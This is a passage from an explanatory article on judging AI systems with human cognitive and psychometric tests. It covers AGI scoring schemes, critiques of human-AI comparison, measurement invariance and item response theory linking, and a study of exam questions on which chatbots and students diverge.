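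| Working memory | Repeat and rearrange a short list, answer questions on a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise objects, rotate shapes, generate images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, judge rhymes and rhythms | 0 | 6 |
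| Speed | Copy text, do sums and react to signals quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An evaluator awards points when a system reaches a stated mark. For example, a system gets the two points for science if it earns the top grade on American Advanced Placement exams in two of three sciences. It gets four points for not inventing facts if its error rate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is below 5% without web search. Neither model earned these. Four more points depend on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker chooses the missing piece of a pattern. Up to two points are for puzzles described in words and up to two for puzzles shown as pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles and average the system's percentiles against a human population. A result below the 50th percentile earns nothing, one from the 50th to just under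 the 90th earns one point, and anything higher earns two, so a system at the 89th percentile gets the same credit as one at the 50th.

To test long-term memory, the evaluator gives the system a story, a phone number or a named procedure, then asks about it after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. The evaluator asks in a new session, with web search and other outside tools switched off.

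Some of the pass marks are human results, such as 86% on a logic benchmark. Others are round numbers given without a human result for comparison, such as 80% on each of five visual reasoning benchmarks, so passing them would not by itself show that a system matches an educated adult. The scheme lists tasks to check, many of them by hand, and has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals, but they see the lack of fixed questions as an advantage because evaluators can switch to better tests as these appear.

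The weights have little to do with CHC theory. Among people, tests of fluid reasoning predict scores on other mental tests well, which would be a reason to weight reasoning more heavily than, say, speed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this correlation may not hold for AI systems, and they chose equal weights because they do not know which abilities matter most in AI. Their list of abilities, however, still comes from correlations among people.

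Other weights would give quite different totals. Three of the ten components (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) are close to school subjects, and they supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If an evaluator averaged those three into one component and kept the other seven, GPT-5 would score 47% and GPT-4 19%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. For example, a system with 90% overall and zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

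### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Five months later, Google DeepMind published a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). This list is based on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind, rather than mainly on factor analysis. Eight of its ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the eight.

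Their evaluation has three stages:

1. **Test the system on many tasks for each faculty.** Each task should target a particular ability, and the set should vary in difficulty and format. The tasks should stay private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. **Give the same tasks to people.** The sample should be large and demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. People should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system.
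3. **Build a cognitive profile.** For each faculty, the evaluator calculates the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms.

The education requirement is a compromise. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but they also want to know how a system will cope with real situations, which require skills that people usually develop as adults and through schooling. The requirement also affects a system's ranking, which would be higher in a sample that included adults who left school earlier.

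The profile avoids the weighting problem because it has no total, but it is easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties matches at least 50% of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the ten scores were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, one person in eleven would be. A system with this profile would be more evenly able than most people, but how unusual it would be depends on correlations that are not yet available from the human sample.

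No real system has a published profile of this kind yet. The three profiles in the proposal describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues also had to decide how to handle abilities that work differently in people and machines. People take in text through another sense, usually by seeing it or touching braille, while a language model receives text as tokens, which its software converts directly into numbers. They therefore treat text perception as a separate kind of perception that people do not have. They describe it as an easier version of reading, because the system need not pick out letters and words in an image, but also as a flawed one, because it causes trouble with spelling. Their minimum standard for AGI is to understand a text at least as well as a person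 who sees it on a page.

Burnell and colleagues depart further from human psychology in how they treat memory. Most research on human memory concerns mechanisms such as short-term and long-term memory, which they consider specific to people and possibly irrelevant to AI. They propose to measure how much information a system keeps, for how long and how accurately, whatever mechanism it uses.

Suppose a company's assistant saves notes about each customer in a database and reads them before every conversation. The DeepMind approach tests the whole assistant, including its built-in tools, so accurate recall of last week's conversation would count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues count long-term storage separately and regard looking things up as a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. They would, however, accept an added module that continually adjusted the model's weights.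 The two scales could therefore give the assistant opposite results for memory, although both come from research on the human mind.

### Do the lists cover general intelligence?

The case for using human dimensions as a scale for AI depends on four premises, which neither team lists in this form:

- The dimensions cover general intelligence.
- They describe what a single mind can do, as well as how people differ.
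- A task that isolates an ability in people isolates the same ability in an AI system.
- The resulting profile predicts how the system will behave on other tasks.

The best argument that human intelligence dimensions cover general intelligence is that people are its only undisputed example. Hendrycks and colleagues add that CHC theory synthesises over a century of factor analysis, and that the makers of almost all major clinical intelligence tests revised them along CHC lines from the late 1990s onwards. These revisions show that clinicians find the abilities useful for describing patients, but they are weaker evidence that the list is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to critics of the theory, and leave out bodily skills and touch.

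The differences between the two lists are also evidence against either list being complete. Metacognition is one of DeepMind's faculties but not one of the ten CHC-based components. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10 points, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Mathematics is a full component of the CHC-based list but part of reasoning and problem solving in DeepMind's. A model with GPT-5's strengths would look better on a list that gives mathematics and writing separate entries. Both lists have ten entries, a number chosen for convenience.

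Neither team claims that its list covers every possible intelligence. Burnell and colleagues think parts of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to AI, and they note that some systems already have capacities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. Researchers who define intelligence without reference to humans would object to starting from a human list. It is reasonable to assume that a human list covers what matters if the goal is an AI that can do what people do, since a serious gap in any of the ten faculties would show that a system had not reached that goal.

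### Do the dimensions apply to a single mind?

A factor describes how people differ, and it may not correspond to anything inside one person. Vocabulary and arithmetic scores could correlate because some children went to better schools, even if no child used a common ability for both. Hendrycks and colleagues compare general intelligence to an engine's horsepower and the broad abilities to the engine's parts. But comparing many cars shows only which parts vary between them, so it would miss a part that is identical in all of them, even if no car could run without it.

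Studies of brain damage give better evidence about single minds, because they show one person losing some abilities while keeping others. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that patients with amnesia could still learn and retain a pattern-analysing skill, which suggests that knowing how to do something is partly separate from knowing facts. Burnell and colleagues use evidence like this, so the faculties they list are better supported as a description of a single human mind than dimensions based on correlations alone.

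AI abilities may not divide up the way human abilities do. If speed were a single ability in a language model, the model should pass or fail most of the speed subtests together. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both passed the same three of the ten (reading, writing and arithmetic) and failed the other seven, which include reacting to a signal and moving a pointer. Similarly, on working memory, GPT-5 earned both points for text, neither of the two for sound and one of the four for images and video. In these results, success depends more on the kind of input or output than on the ability the component is named after. Two models from one company are too few to establish a pattern, but a psychologist who saw only these results might well sort the tasks into text, sound and images.

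### Does a task isolate the same ability in AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose narrow tasks so that a system could not use one ability to make up for lacking another, but their tasks suggest that this is hard to prevent.

One working memory item is to repeat a short list of words and numbers. A person has to hold the list in mind after hearing it. A language model usually still has the list in its prompt and computes each new token from the preceding text, so it is more like someone copying from a sheet of paper. GPT-4 earned both points for working memory with text, but this does not show that it has anything like the limited store that the task measures in people.

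Asking a person how many times "r" occurs in "raspberry" tests whether they can recognise letters and decode words. If a child failed this kind of task, that would be a reason to check her reading. GPT-4 got no credit for it, although it earned all three points for writing, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the failure to its trouble with individual tokens.

The test for quickly naming objects has a similar problem. It includes the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. They slow down when the word names a different colour, because they read it automatically and this interferes with their answer. Hendrycks and colleagues require a slowdown of less than 90 milliseconds. A program that took ten seconds on every word would meet this condition, because it would have no slowdown, even though it would be very slow at naming things.

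Systems can fail other tasks for practical reasons. A system gets no point for answering questions about a long film if it cannot process the film, which might be because the product limits the size of uploads. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tests combine several abilities. A question about a film, for example, involves vision, hearing and working memory.

Evaluators can reduce these problems by varying the format, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, to see whether success depends on it. They can also turn off tools, but this changes the system being tested. DeepMind gives the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the web, the evaluator is testing its ability to search, but if she disables search, she is no longer testing the product that people use. Evaluators have to make this kind of decision for each task, and the human version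 of the test offers little guidance because its designers never had to consider a test-taker with built-in search.

### The "ontological error"

The critics object to more than flawed tasks. At ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, Sühr and colleagues argued that treating an AI's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing exists. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died.

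Population mismatch means that the test-taker is outside the group used to calibrate the test. The items, loadings and scoring rules come from people's answers and may not suit a language model. For example, Sühr and colleagues use a questionnaire item that asks whether the test-taker is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%. An evaluator who scored GPT-4's answers with the usual key would get an open-mindedness score that has little to do with the trait.

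That example has weaknesses. Runs of one model differ because the software draws tokens at random, which is unlike the way people differ. The analysis also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because they got the same answer in every run. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They did so because there is no agreed population of models to sample, which also makes it hard to formally test measurement invariance.

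Construct mismatch means that a trait may not carry over to AI even if the loadings did. Psychological traits summarise the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives, and a useful summary of AI systems' behaviour may be quite different. Speed, for example, is fairly stable in people, but a company can speed up its model overnight by running it on better chips.

Similar scores are also weak evidence of a shared trait. On a personality scale from 1 to 5, human averages are between about 2.9 and 3.7. A program that chose "agree a little" for every statement would score 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on those with reversed scoring. Its average on a balanced scale would be 3, so it would look like a typical person. This criticism is weaker for ability tests, because a program can't solve hard equations by repeating one answer.

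The objection does not apply equally to the two AGI schemes. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to learn whether AI systems have the underlying narrow abilities that people have, the kind of inference that Sühr and colleagues reject. But Olawale Salaudeen, first author of *Measurement to Meaning*, co-authored both the Hendrycks and Sühr papers. He also helped to organise a workshop on AI measurement, described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), where he said that AI models may well have traits very different from those that explain human behaviour.

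The workshop's participants stood at different places in a room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. They reached almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for AI, or whether AI systems have it. One popular topic was the jingle fallacy, psychometricians' term for treating two different things as the same because they share a name. The opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, is treating related things as different because of their labels. Stanford HAI cites "reasoning" as an example of the jingle fallacy, arguing that AI systems are more likely to be recognising patterns or making statistical inferences. That argument assumes that statistical inference cannot amount to reasoning, which is part of what the participants disagreed about.

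### Recording what a system achieves without explaining how

A defender of human scales can answer that scoring a system on them need not mean attributing any human trait to it. This reply draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The computational level is what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents the information and which steps it takes. The implementational level is the physical machinery, such as neurons or chips. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both add, so they are alike at the computational level, though they differ at the other two. Burnell and colleagues cite Marr in explaining that their taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so.

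This answers much of the objection. The rotation model from the algebra example does the same job as a student who solves equations step by step, so a scale of achievement can include both. The recall model fails even by this standard, and an evaluator can discover the failure without examining the model's internals if the tasks are private and varied, as the DeepMind protocol requires.

The reply works only if the faculties are defined by results, and some are defined partly by process. Burnell and colleagues say that automatic pattern matching would typically not count as reasoning, so a correct answer alone cannot show that a system reasoned. They also define attention as a way of focusing cognitive resources. Confidence calibration, part of metacognition, is easier to defend because an evaluator can check whether answers that a system gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time,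 however the system arrived at that figure.

Staying neutral about how a system solves problems also limits what an evaluator can infer. Someone who knows that a student solves equations by the usual steps can guess what mistakes she will make, such as losing a minus sign. An evaluator who knows only the rotation model's percentile cannot guess its mistakes in this way.

### Does the profile predict behaviour?

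Psychologists have checked many predictions from human mental tests against results at school and work. No comparable record exists for the AI profiles. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to do badly in complicated dealings with people. They call these expectations theoretical and say researchers still need to show the connection. Hendrycks and colleagues do not present their score as a direct predictor of automation or of AI's spread through the economy.

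Sühr and colleagues are more pessimistic and see little reason to expect "intelligence" in a machine to predict performance in new situations as well as it does in people. They cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave models questionnaires designed for humans about sexism, racism and morality and found that the scores were not a valid guide to the models' behavior on related tasks. Those questionnaires measure attitudes, so the result does not show whether tests of memory or reasoning would fail in the same way.

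Some anecdotal evidence supports one of the zeros in the table. Sühr and colleagues warn against trusting AI just because it passed a bar exam, and they give the example of three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but scored zero on avoiding invented facts, and the zero is a better warning of this kind of error. Hendrycks and colleagues match most of their tests to narrow CHC abilities, but not the test that produced this zero. That test may look useful because it measures a failing common in language models.

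An accurate profile can also be a poor guide to how a particular product will perform. GPT-5's zero for long-term storage accurately describes a model that starts each session afresh, but it does not predict how well the model will work with a good note-keeping system. Profiles leave out what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks, which they would measure separately. They regard cognitive tests as a way to explain failures and guide improvements, and they say that anyone who deploys a system must also test it on the actual work. A hospital that wants AI to summarise patients' records would therefore need to check the summaries, even if the system ranked in a high percentile for memory.

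## How to test whether a score means the same for people and AI systems

Percentiles and human baselines compare a model with people, which is misleading if a model and a person with different levels of ability can get the same score. Testing a model on the actual work requires no such comparison. Psychometricians faced this problem long before AI, when they compared men with women or one country with another. They require measurement invariance for a sound comparison and have developed ways to test for it.

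### The condition

The definition that Sühr and colleagues apply to AI comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. He credited it to Mellenbergh, later a co-author of the causal definition of validity:

F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait)

Here X is the set of answers and F is its probability distribution. The left side describes the answers of test-takers who have a given level of the trait and belong to a given group. The right side ignores the group. If the two are equal at every level, then once a test-taker's level is known, knowing whether it is a person or a language model does not help predict its answers. The groups can still differ in their average level, because the condition rules out only differences in answers that the trait does not explain.

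The definition presupposes that both groups have the trait. Meredith starts from a parent population for which the test is an appropriate measure, an idea he calls "slippery at best". An evaluator who tests for invariance between people and language models therefore provisionally assumes that one trait could explain both sets of answers. The data can count against this assumption but cannot prove it, because two different mechanisms could produce the same pattern of answers.

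### Four levels of invariance

To test this condition, an analyst needs a model that connects the trait to the answers. The usual choice is the factor model, now with an intercept, which the version for standardised scores did not need:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The intercept is the expected score of a test-taker whose trait level is zero. Suppose that people's scores on a mathematics test have an intercept of 50 and a loading of 10, so a person one unit above zero can expect 60. Suppose also that leaked answers raise the intercept for language models to 65 but leave the loading at 10. A model half a unit below zero can then also expect 60, although it is 1.5 units less able than the person. Two models whose scores differ by 10 points still differ by one unit of ability, just as two people would.

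Researchers therefore distinguish levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one above it.

| Level | What must match between the groups | What an evaluator can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests depend on which traits, and in which direction | Whether the same list of traits describes both groups |
| Metric | The loadings | Differences within each group, and how the trait relates to other things |
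| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts | The groups' average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The amount of noise | Individual scores across groups, including decisions based on a pass mark |

Noise in test scores matters even when it averages out to zero. Suppose two equally able candidates from different groups can each expect 70 on a test with a pass mark of 75. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points in one group and 10 in the other, the first candidate passes about 16% of the time and the second about 31%. This is why Meredith considered strict invariance essential for people who use tests to make decisions, though he thought scientists could learn something at every level of invariance.

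Analysts test the levels with multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the factor model to both groups at once and add the requirements one by one. If the fit becomes clearly worse at some step, that level fails.

Meredith tested strict invariance on twelve mental tests, six of them from a Wechsler scale, that 86 women and 71 men had taken at about age 53. He measured misfit with a chi-square statistic, which should be close to its degrees of freedom if the model is right. Under strict invariance it was 191 with 137 degrees of freedom, and a misfit this large would occur about twice in a thousand tries if the model were true. The model fitted well only when he let men and women differ in the intercepts and noise of some tests. One of these was general information, where Meredith was almost sure the difference arose because these men had more education than the women.

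He also pooled the men and women without accounting for sex. The analysis then produced a fourth factor that made sense only as the difference between the sexes. An analyst who pooled people and language models could similarly mistake a difference between the groups for a mental ability.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

For single questions marked right or wrong, psychometricians use item response theory (IRT), which many AI researchers have taken up. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies its two-parameter version to AI agents. The probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

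P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Difficulty here is not the share of people who get the item right, as it is in College Board's trials. It is the level of ability that gives a test-taker a 50% chance. If a = 1, someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and someone two units above has an 88% chance. If a = 2, one unit is enough for 88%, so the item separates strong from weak test-takers more sharply.

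Two models can have the same accuracy but different abilities in this sense. If a test has two items of difficulty 0, one with a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5, a model that gets only the first right and a model that gets only the second right both have an accuracy of 50%. Their best-fitting abilities are about +0.86 and −0.86, because the formula gives more weight to the item with higher discrimination. If the discriminations are estimated from people's answers, a language model's ability estimate depends on weights that may not suit it.

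An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if its discrimination (a) or difficulty (b) differs between groups, so that a person and a model with the same ability (θ) have different chances of answering it correctly. A difference in difficulty alone favours one group at every level of ability. A difference in discrimination can favour one group among weak test-takers and the other among strong ones.

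The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, the oldest common way to look for DIF, doesn't require an estimate of θ. The analyst compares the two groups' odds of success on an item among test-takers with similar total scores. Researchers have begun to do this kind of analysis with people and AI as the groups. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026) uses it to find exam questions that are especially vulnerable to cheating with a chatbot.

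The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for an item to be biased. If language models do worse on a geometry question than equally able people because they misread its diagram, the question is unfair to them only if the test is not meant to measure diagram reading.

### Two items that trade places

A two-item example shows how large the effect of DIF can be. Suppose both items have discrimination a = 1, and people and language models all have ability θ = 0. For people, item A has a difficulty of −1 and item B has a difficulty of +1. For models, these difficulties are swapped. A person's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, on item A and 1/(1 + exp(1)), or 27%, on item B.

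| | Item A | Item B | One A and one B | One A and three Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 27% | 1.0 correct out of 2 | 1.54 out of 4 (38%) |
| Models | 27% | 73% | 1.0 correct out of 2 | 2.46 out of 4 (62%) |

On the two-item test, people and models get the same average, although they disagree about which item is hard. On the test with three Bs and one A, the models lead by 23 percentage points, and on a test with three As and one B, people would lead by as much. Nobody's ability differs between these tests, so the change in the result comes from the mix of items the test's author chose.

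Suppose a benchmark includes some questions about obscure facts and others that ask the test-taker to count objects in a picture. Adding more obscure facts makes models look better relative to people, even if no model has improved. Humanity's Last Exam shifted its mix the other way by rejecting questions that leading models could answer. A human baseline on the same questions corrects for overall difficulty but not for the mix, so "the model beats the average person" applies only to that selection of questions.

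### The linking problem

In the example, people and models had equal ability by assumption. With real data, an evaluator has to determine whether their abilities are equal, and the answers alone are not enough. The formula depends on the difference θ − b, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The scale has no natural zero, so analysts usually set the average ability of the group they are studying to 0.

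Suppose an analyst does this separately for people and for models and gets the swapped difficulties above. To compare the groups, she has to put both on one scale, which psychometricians call linking. Here the result depends entirely on what she assumes:

- **Item A is equally hard for both groups.** Its difficulty must then be −1 for models too, so she lowers everything on the models' scale by 2. The models' average ability becomes −2, well below people's.
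- **Item B is equally hard for both groups.** She raises everything on the models' scale by 2, and the models' average ability becomes +2, well above people's.
- **The two items are equally hard on average.** She leaves the scales alone, and the groups have equal ability.

All three versions predict the same answers. The data show only that B is two units harder than A for people and two units easier than A for models. To tell which group is more able, the analyst needs at least one anchor, an item she assumes is equally hard for people and models of the same ability.

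Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, addressed the same problem when comparing mood ratings from Minnesota and China. They explained that a common scale requires full or partial invariance with either method. Under partial invariance, some items function differently between the groups and the rest serve as anchors.

With a long test, an analyst can search for anchors by starting with all the items, removing those that show DIF, recalculating everyone's score from the remaining items, and repeating until the list stops changing. This works well when most items work the same way for people and models. But suppose 30 of 50 items are easier for models than for equally able people, all by the same amount. The search will tend to keep those 30 as anchors, overestimate the models' ability, and flag the other 20 items as biased against models.

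An analyst comparing groups of people can often defend her anchors by other means. A problem such as 7 × 8 probably makes the same demands on a pupil in Minnesota and a pupil in China, because both learned multiplication in roughly the same way. Researchers have no comparable understanding of which questions make the same demands on a person and a language model. A question that looks equally simple for both may not be, as GPT-4's trouble with counting letters suggests.

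Linking also cannot detect a change that affects every item equally. If leaked answers make every question one unit easier for models, their results are the same as if their ability were one unit higher. An analysis of DIF would then find no problem with the recall model's algebra test. Leaks usually affect some items more than others, and the analysis can detect those differences.

Researchers who compare only AI systems also need anchors. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends IRT partly because it allows direct comparison of systems that took different sets of items. That comparison is valid only after researchers link the sets. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of 1,055 programming contest problems. Its developers tested some older models on only the first 713 or 880 problems. Those shared problems are the obvious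 anchors, but they are poor ones if newer models have seen the published solutions in training.

### What is a population of models?

An analyst estimates factor loadings, item difficulties and item discriminations from a sample of test takers, but there is no agreed population of AI systems to sample. Researchers have tried sampling different models, repeated runs of one model, and one model playing many roles.

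Treating each model as one test-taker is closest to human testing. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) does this with 56 models and finds that a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale explains most of the variation between models but little of the variation between people. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* calibrates more than 5,000 questions using the answers of 192 models. These samples are small for the number of questions, whereas human testing usually has far more test-takers than questions. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 48 models for the 12,257 questions of MMLU-Pro and 19 models for 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

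Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four IRT estimation methods on simulated answers. They based the simulations on realistic item properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks and covered 18,000 conditions. Because they had generated the data, they could compare the estimates with the true values. The classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal curve. Models' abilities often form clusters, so the problem with non-normal abilities may well arise in practice.

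Models can form clusters because those adapted from the same original share much of its knowledge and many of its mistakes. Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of overlap. If N test-takers come in families of m, and scores within a family correlate at ρ, the group provides about as much information about an average as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent test-takers. For 200 models in ten families of 20 with a correlation of 0.8, that is about 12, so treating the 200 models as independent would greatly overstate the precision of the average.

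AI models may not form a single group. Meredith warned that a test can be invariant between men and women but not when the researcher also divides them by age. Similarly, a set of item difficulties that fits models on average may fit neither the recall model nor the rotation model. Sühr and colleagues add that developers train models on different data and to different degrees, so a benchmark may not be invariant even from one model to the next. A 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, treats each prompt format as a separate group. It notes that changing the prompt, unlike comparing different groups of people, can alter both how hard the task is and how capable the model is.

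Many runs of one model amount to one test-taker answering many times. In the factor model, answers vary because of the trait and because of noise. If every run has the same trait level, only the noise varies. When each question also goes into a fresh prompt, chance variation in one answer doesn't affect the next, so the answers to different questions are uncorrelated across runs. Factor analysis estimates loadings from correlations between questions, so repeated runs are a poor way to estimate loadings, though a good way to measure the noise.

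Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that their models' answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. They created variation in two ways. One was to give the model a short description of a person to imitate, such as someone who loves to hike. The other was to fix the answer to the first question and ask the other 59 in the same conversation, where the model's earlier answers could influence its later ones.

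Both methods produce usable statistics, but it isn't clear what those statistics describe. Variation between roles depends on which roles the researcher wrote and how the model portrays such people. It may be a poor guide to how the model behaves without a role. Variation that spreads from the first answer may show only that a model tends to continue a conversation consistently. The 2023 paper points out that nobody knows how such instructions would affect the validity of a personality test given to people.

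Assigning a model roles makes more sense when the researcher wants it to stand in for people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gives models demographic and other information about people, and checks whether the answers of these "digital twins" to a personality questionnaire have the same structure as human answers. A match would support using the twins in survey research, but it would not show that the model itself had any of the personalities it imitated.

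### When invariance fails between people

Tests often fail invariance between groups of people, which is an objection to demanding it between people and AI systems. The men and women Meredith compared lived in the same country and took part in the same research project, but still did not meet the strict standard. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, reports that the human survey behind it fails scalar invariance across populations. Meredith called the various forms of invariance idealisations that nobody can conclusively establish in practice.

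Specialists disagree about how much violations of invariance matter. Wu, Li and Zumbo, writing about comparisons between countries, treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing constructs. *GYROval* cites researchers who think this requirement is far too restrictive, and a reply by Meuleman and colleagues that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Many researchers settle for partial invariance.

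A failed test of strict invariance is therefore not enough to rule out a comparison between people and AI. That standard would also rule out many international rankings and comparisons between men and women. It is more useful to estimate how much the failure could change the result. Suppose a 40-item test contains two items like B, and the other 38 work the same way in both groups. If people and models have equal ability, the two items put the models ahead by about 2.3 percentage points. That could account for all of a 2-point lead, but only a small part of a 20-point lead.

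The size of an invariance failure is also likely to be harder to judge when comparing people with AI systems than when comparing groups of people. Partial invariance depends on anchors, which are hard to justify for people and language models. Psychologists can also check whether a test predicts outcomes equally well in two human groups, but evaluators can rarely do this for people and AI systems. An analyst can repeat the linking with several plausible sets of anchors and report the range of results. If some sets put the models ahead and others put people ahead, the data do not support a ranking.

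If models are more likely than people to answer each item correctly, no mix of those items can put people ahead on percentage correct. This result avoids the linking problem, and an evaluator can check for it without a factor model, an anchor or a population of models. But it concerns only performance on those items, and a recall model that had seen all the answers would also pass the check.

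## What comparisons of human and AI test answers have found

When people and models take the same test, one group seldom does better on every question. On a chemistry test with 22 questions, six chatbots did better than high-school students on 14 questions and worse on the other eight. The average scores were close, at 76% for the chatbots and 71% for the students, but the two groups found quite different questions hard.

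### A chemistry test and a university entrance exam

Licol Zeinfeld, Alona Strugatski, Giora Alexandron and colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science report this result in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. The chemistry test was a diagnostic that 931 students took while preparing for their school-leaving exam. The researchers also used the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken. Both tests are multiple-choice and include figures, images and formulas.

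The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. In 20 separate sessions per chatbot, the researchers attached each test as a PDF in the ordinary web interface and asked for a list of final answers. They treated each of the 120 answer sheets as an artificial student.

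The researchers looked for differential item functioning with two methods, matching students and chatbots on their scores on the rest of the test. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 entrance exam questions. Logistic regression, which predicts success on a question from the score on the other questions and whether the test-taker is a chatbot, flagged ten questions on each test. This method can detect gaps that change with ability. Seven of the ten flagged entrance exam questions had such a gap, so no single number describes how much harder or easier they are for chatbots.

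To decide which method to trust, the researchers ran a placebo test. They replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen human test-takers, 50 times for each test, so every flagged question was a false alarm. Mantel-Haenszel produced scattered false alarms on both tests. The regression produced none on the entrance exam, and its false alarms on the chemistry test were mostly in three questions that barely correlated with the rest of the test (0.11, 0.08 and 0.04). More than 90% of students answered each of these questions correctly, which probably explains the low correlations. Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend using the regression only on questions that correlate with the rest of the test at 0.20 or more. That rule removes one of the ten flagged chemistry questions.

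Two chemistry specialists then read the flagged chemistry questions and discussed eight of the ten. One of the specialists leads the national team that analyses the school-leaving exam each year.

| Question | What it involves | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whether table salt consists of atoms or ions | 56% | 87% |
| 16 | Tracking a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
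| 17 | Conservation of mass in an experiment | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | Oxidation states and electron transfer | 37% | 80% |
| 6 | Interpreting a picture of a solution | 92% | 48% |
| 7 | Interpreting a picture of a solution | 97% | 67% |
| 14 | Calculating a mass from a volume of gas | 83% | 46% |
| 15 | Comparing gas volumes "measured under the same conditions" | 78% | 37% |

The specialists' account of question 12 helps explain how such gaps arise. One of the wrong answers appeals to the many students who believe that sodium chloride consists of atoms. Test-makers write such options to separate students who understand the material from those who hold a common misconception. The question is easy for a chatbot without the misconception. Zeinfeld and colleagues note that this conflicts with earlier work, which found that language models shared students' misconceptions to a moderate degree.

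On questions 6 and 7, the specialists thought the chatbots had trouble with conventions of chemical diagrams, such as leaving out solvent molecules. Question 15 depends on a hint in the wording. Students recognised more often than the chatbots did that gas volumes measured under the same conditions are proportional to the amounts of gas.

These explanations are plausible guesses. The specialists knew which group each question favoured before they analysed it, and they did not examine unflagged questions for comparison. They attribute the chatbots' failures on question 14 partly to its long chain of calculations, but question 16, on which the chatbots did far better than students, also has several stages. They do not discuss question 22, on which the chatbots had their lowest score (24%, compared with 66% for students).

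The statistics also have weaknesses. The two tables of flagged questions give opposite directions for the same questions, though the raw scores support the regression's table, which the specialists used. The 120 answer sheets came from only six chatbots, while the placebo groups consisted of different people, so the placebo test could not show whether repeated answers from the same chatbot made the gaps look more certain than they were. The newer chatbots also scored much higher than the older ones, and Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the newer chatbots may have seen the questions in training.

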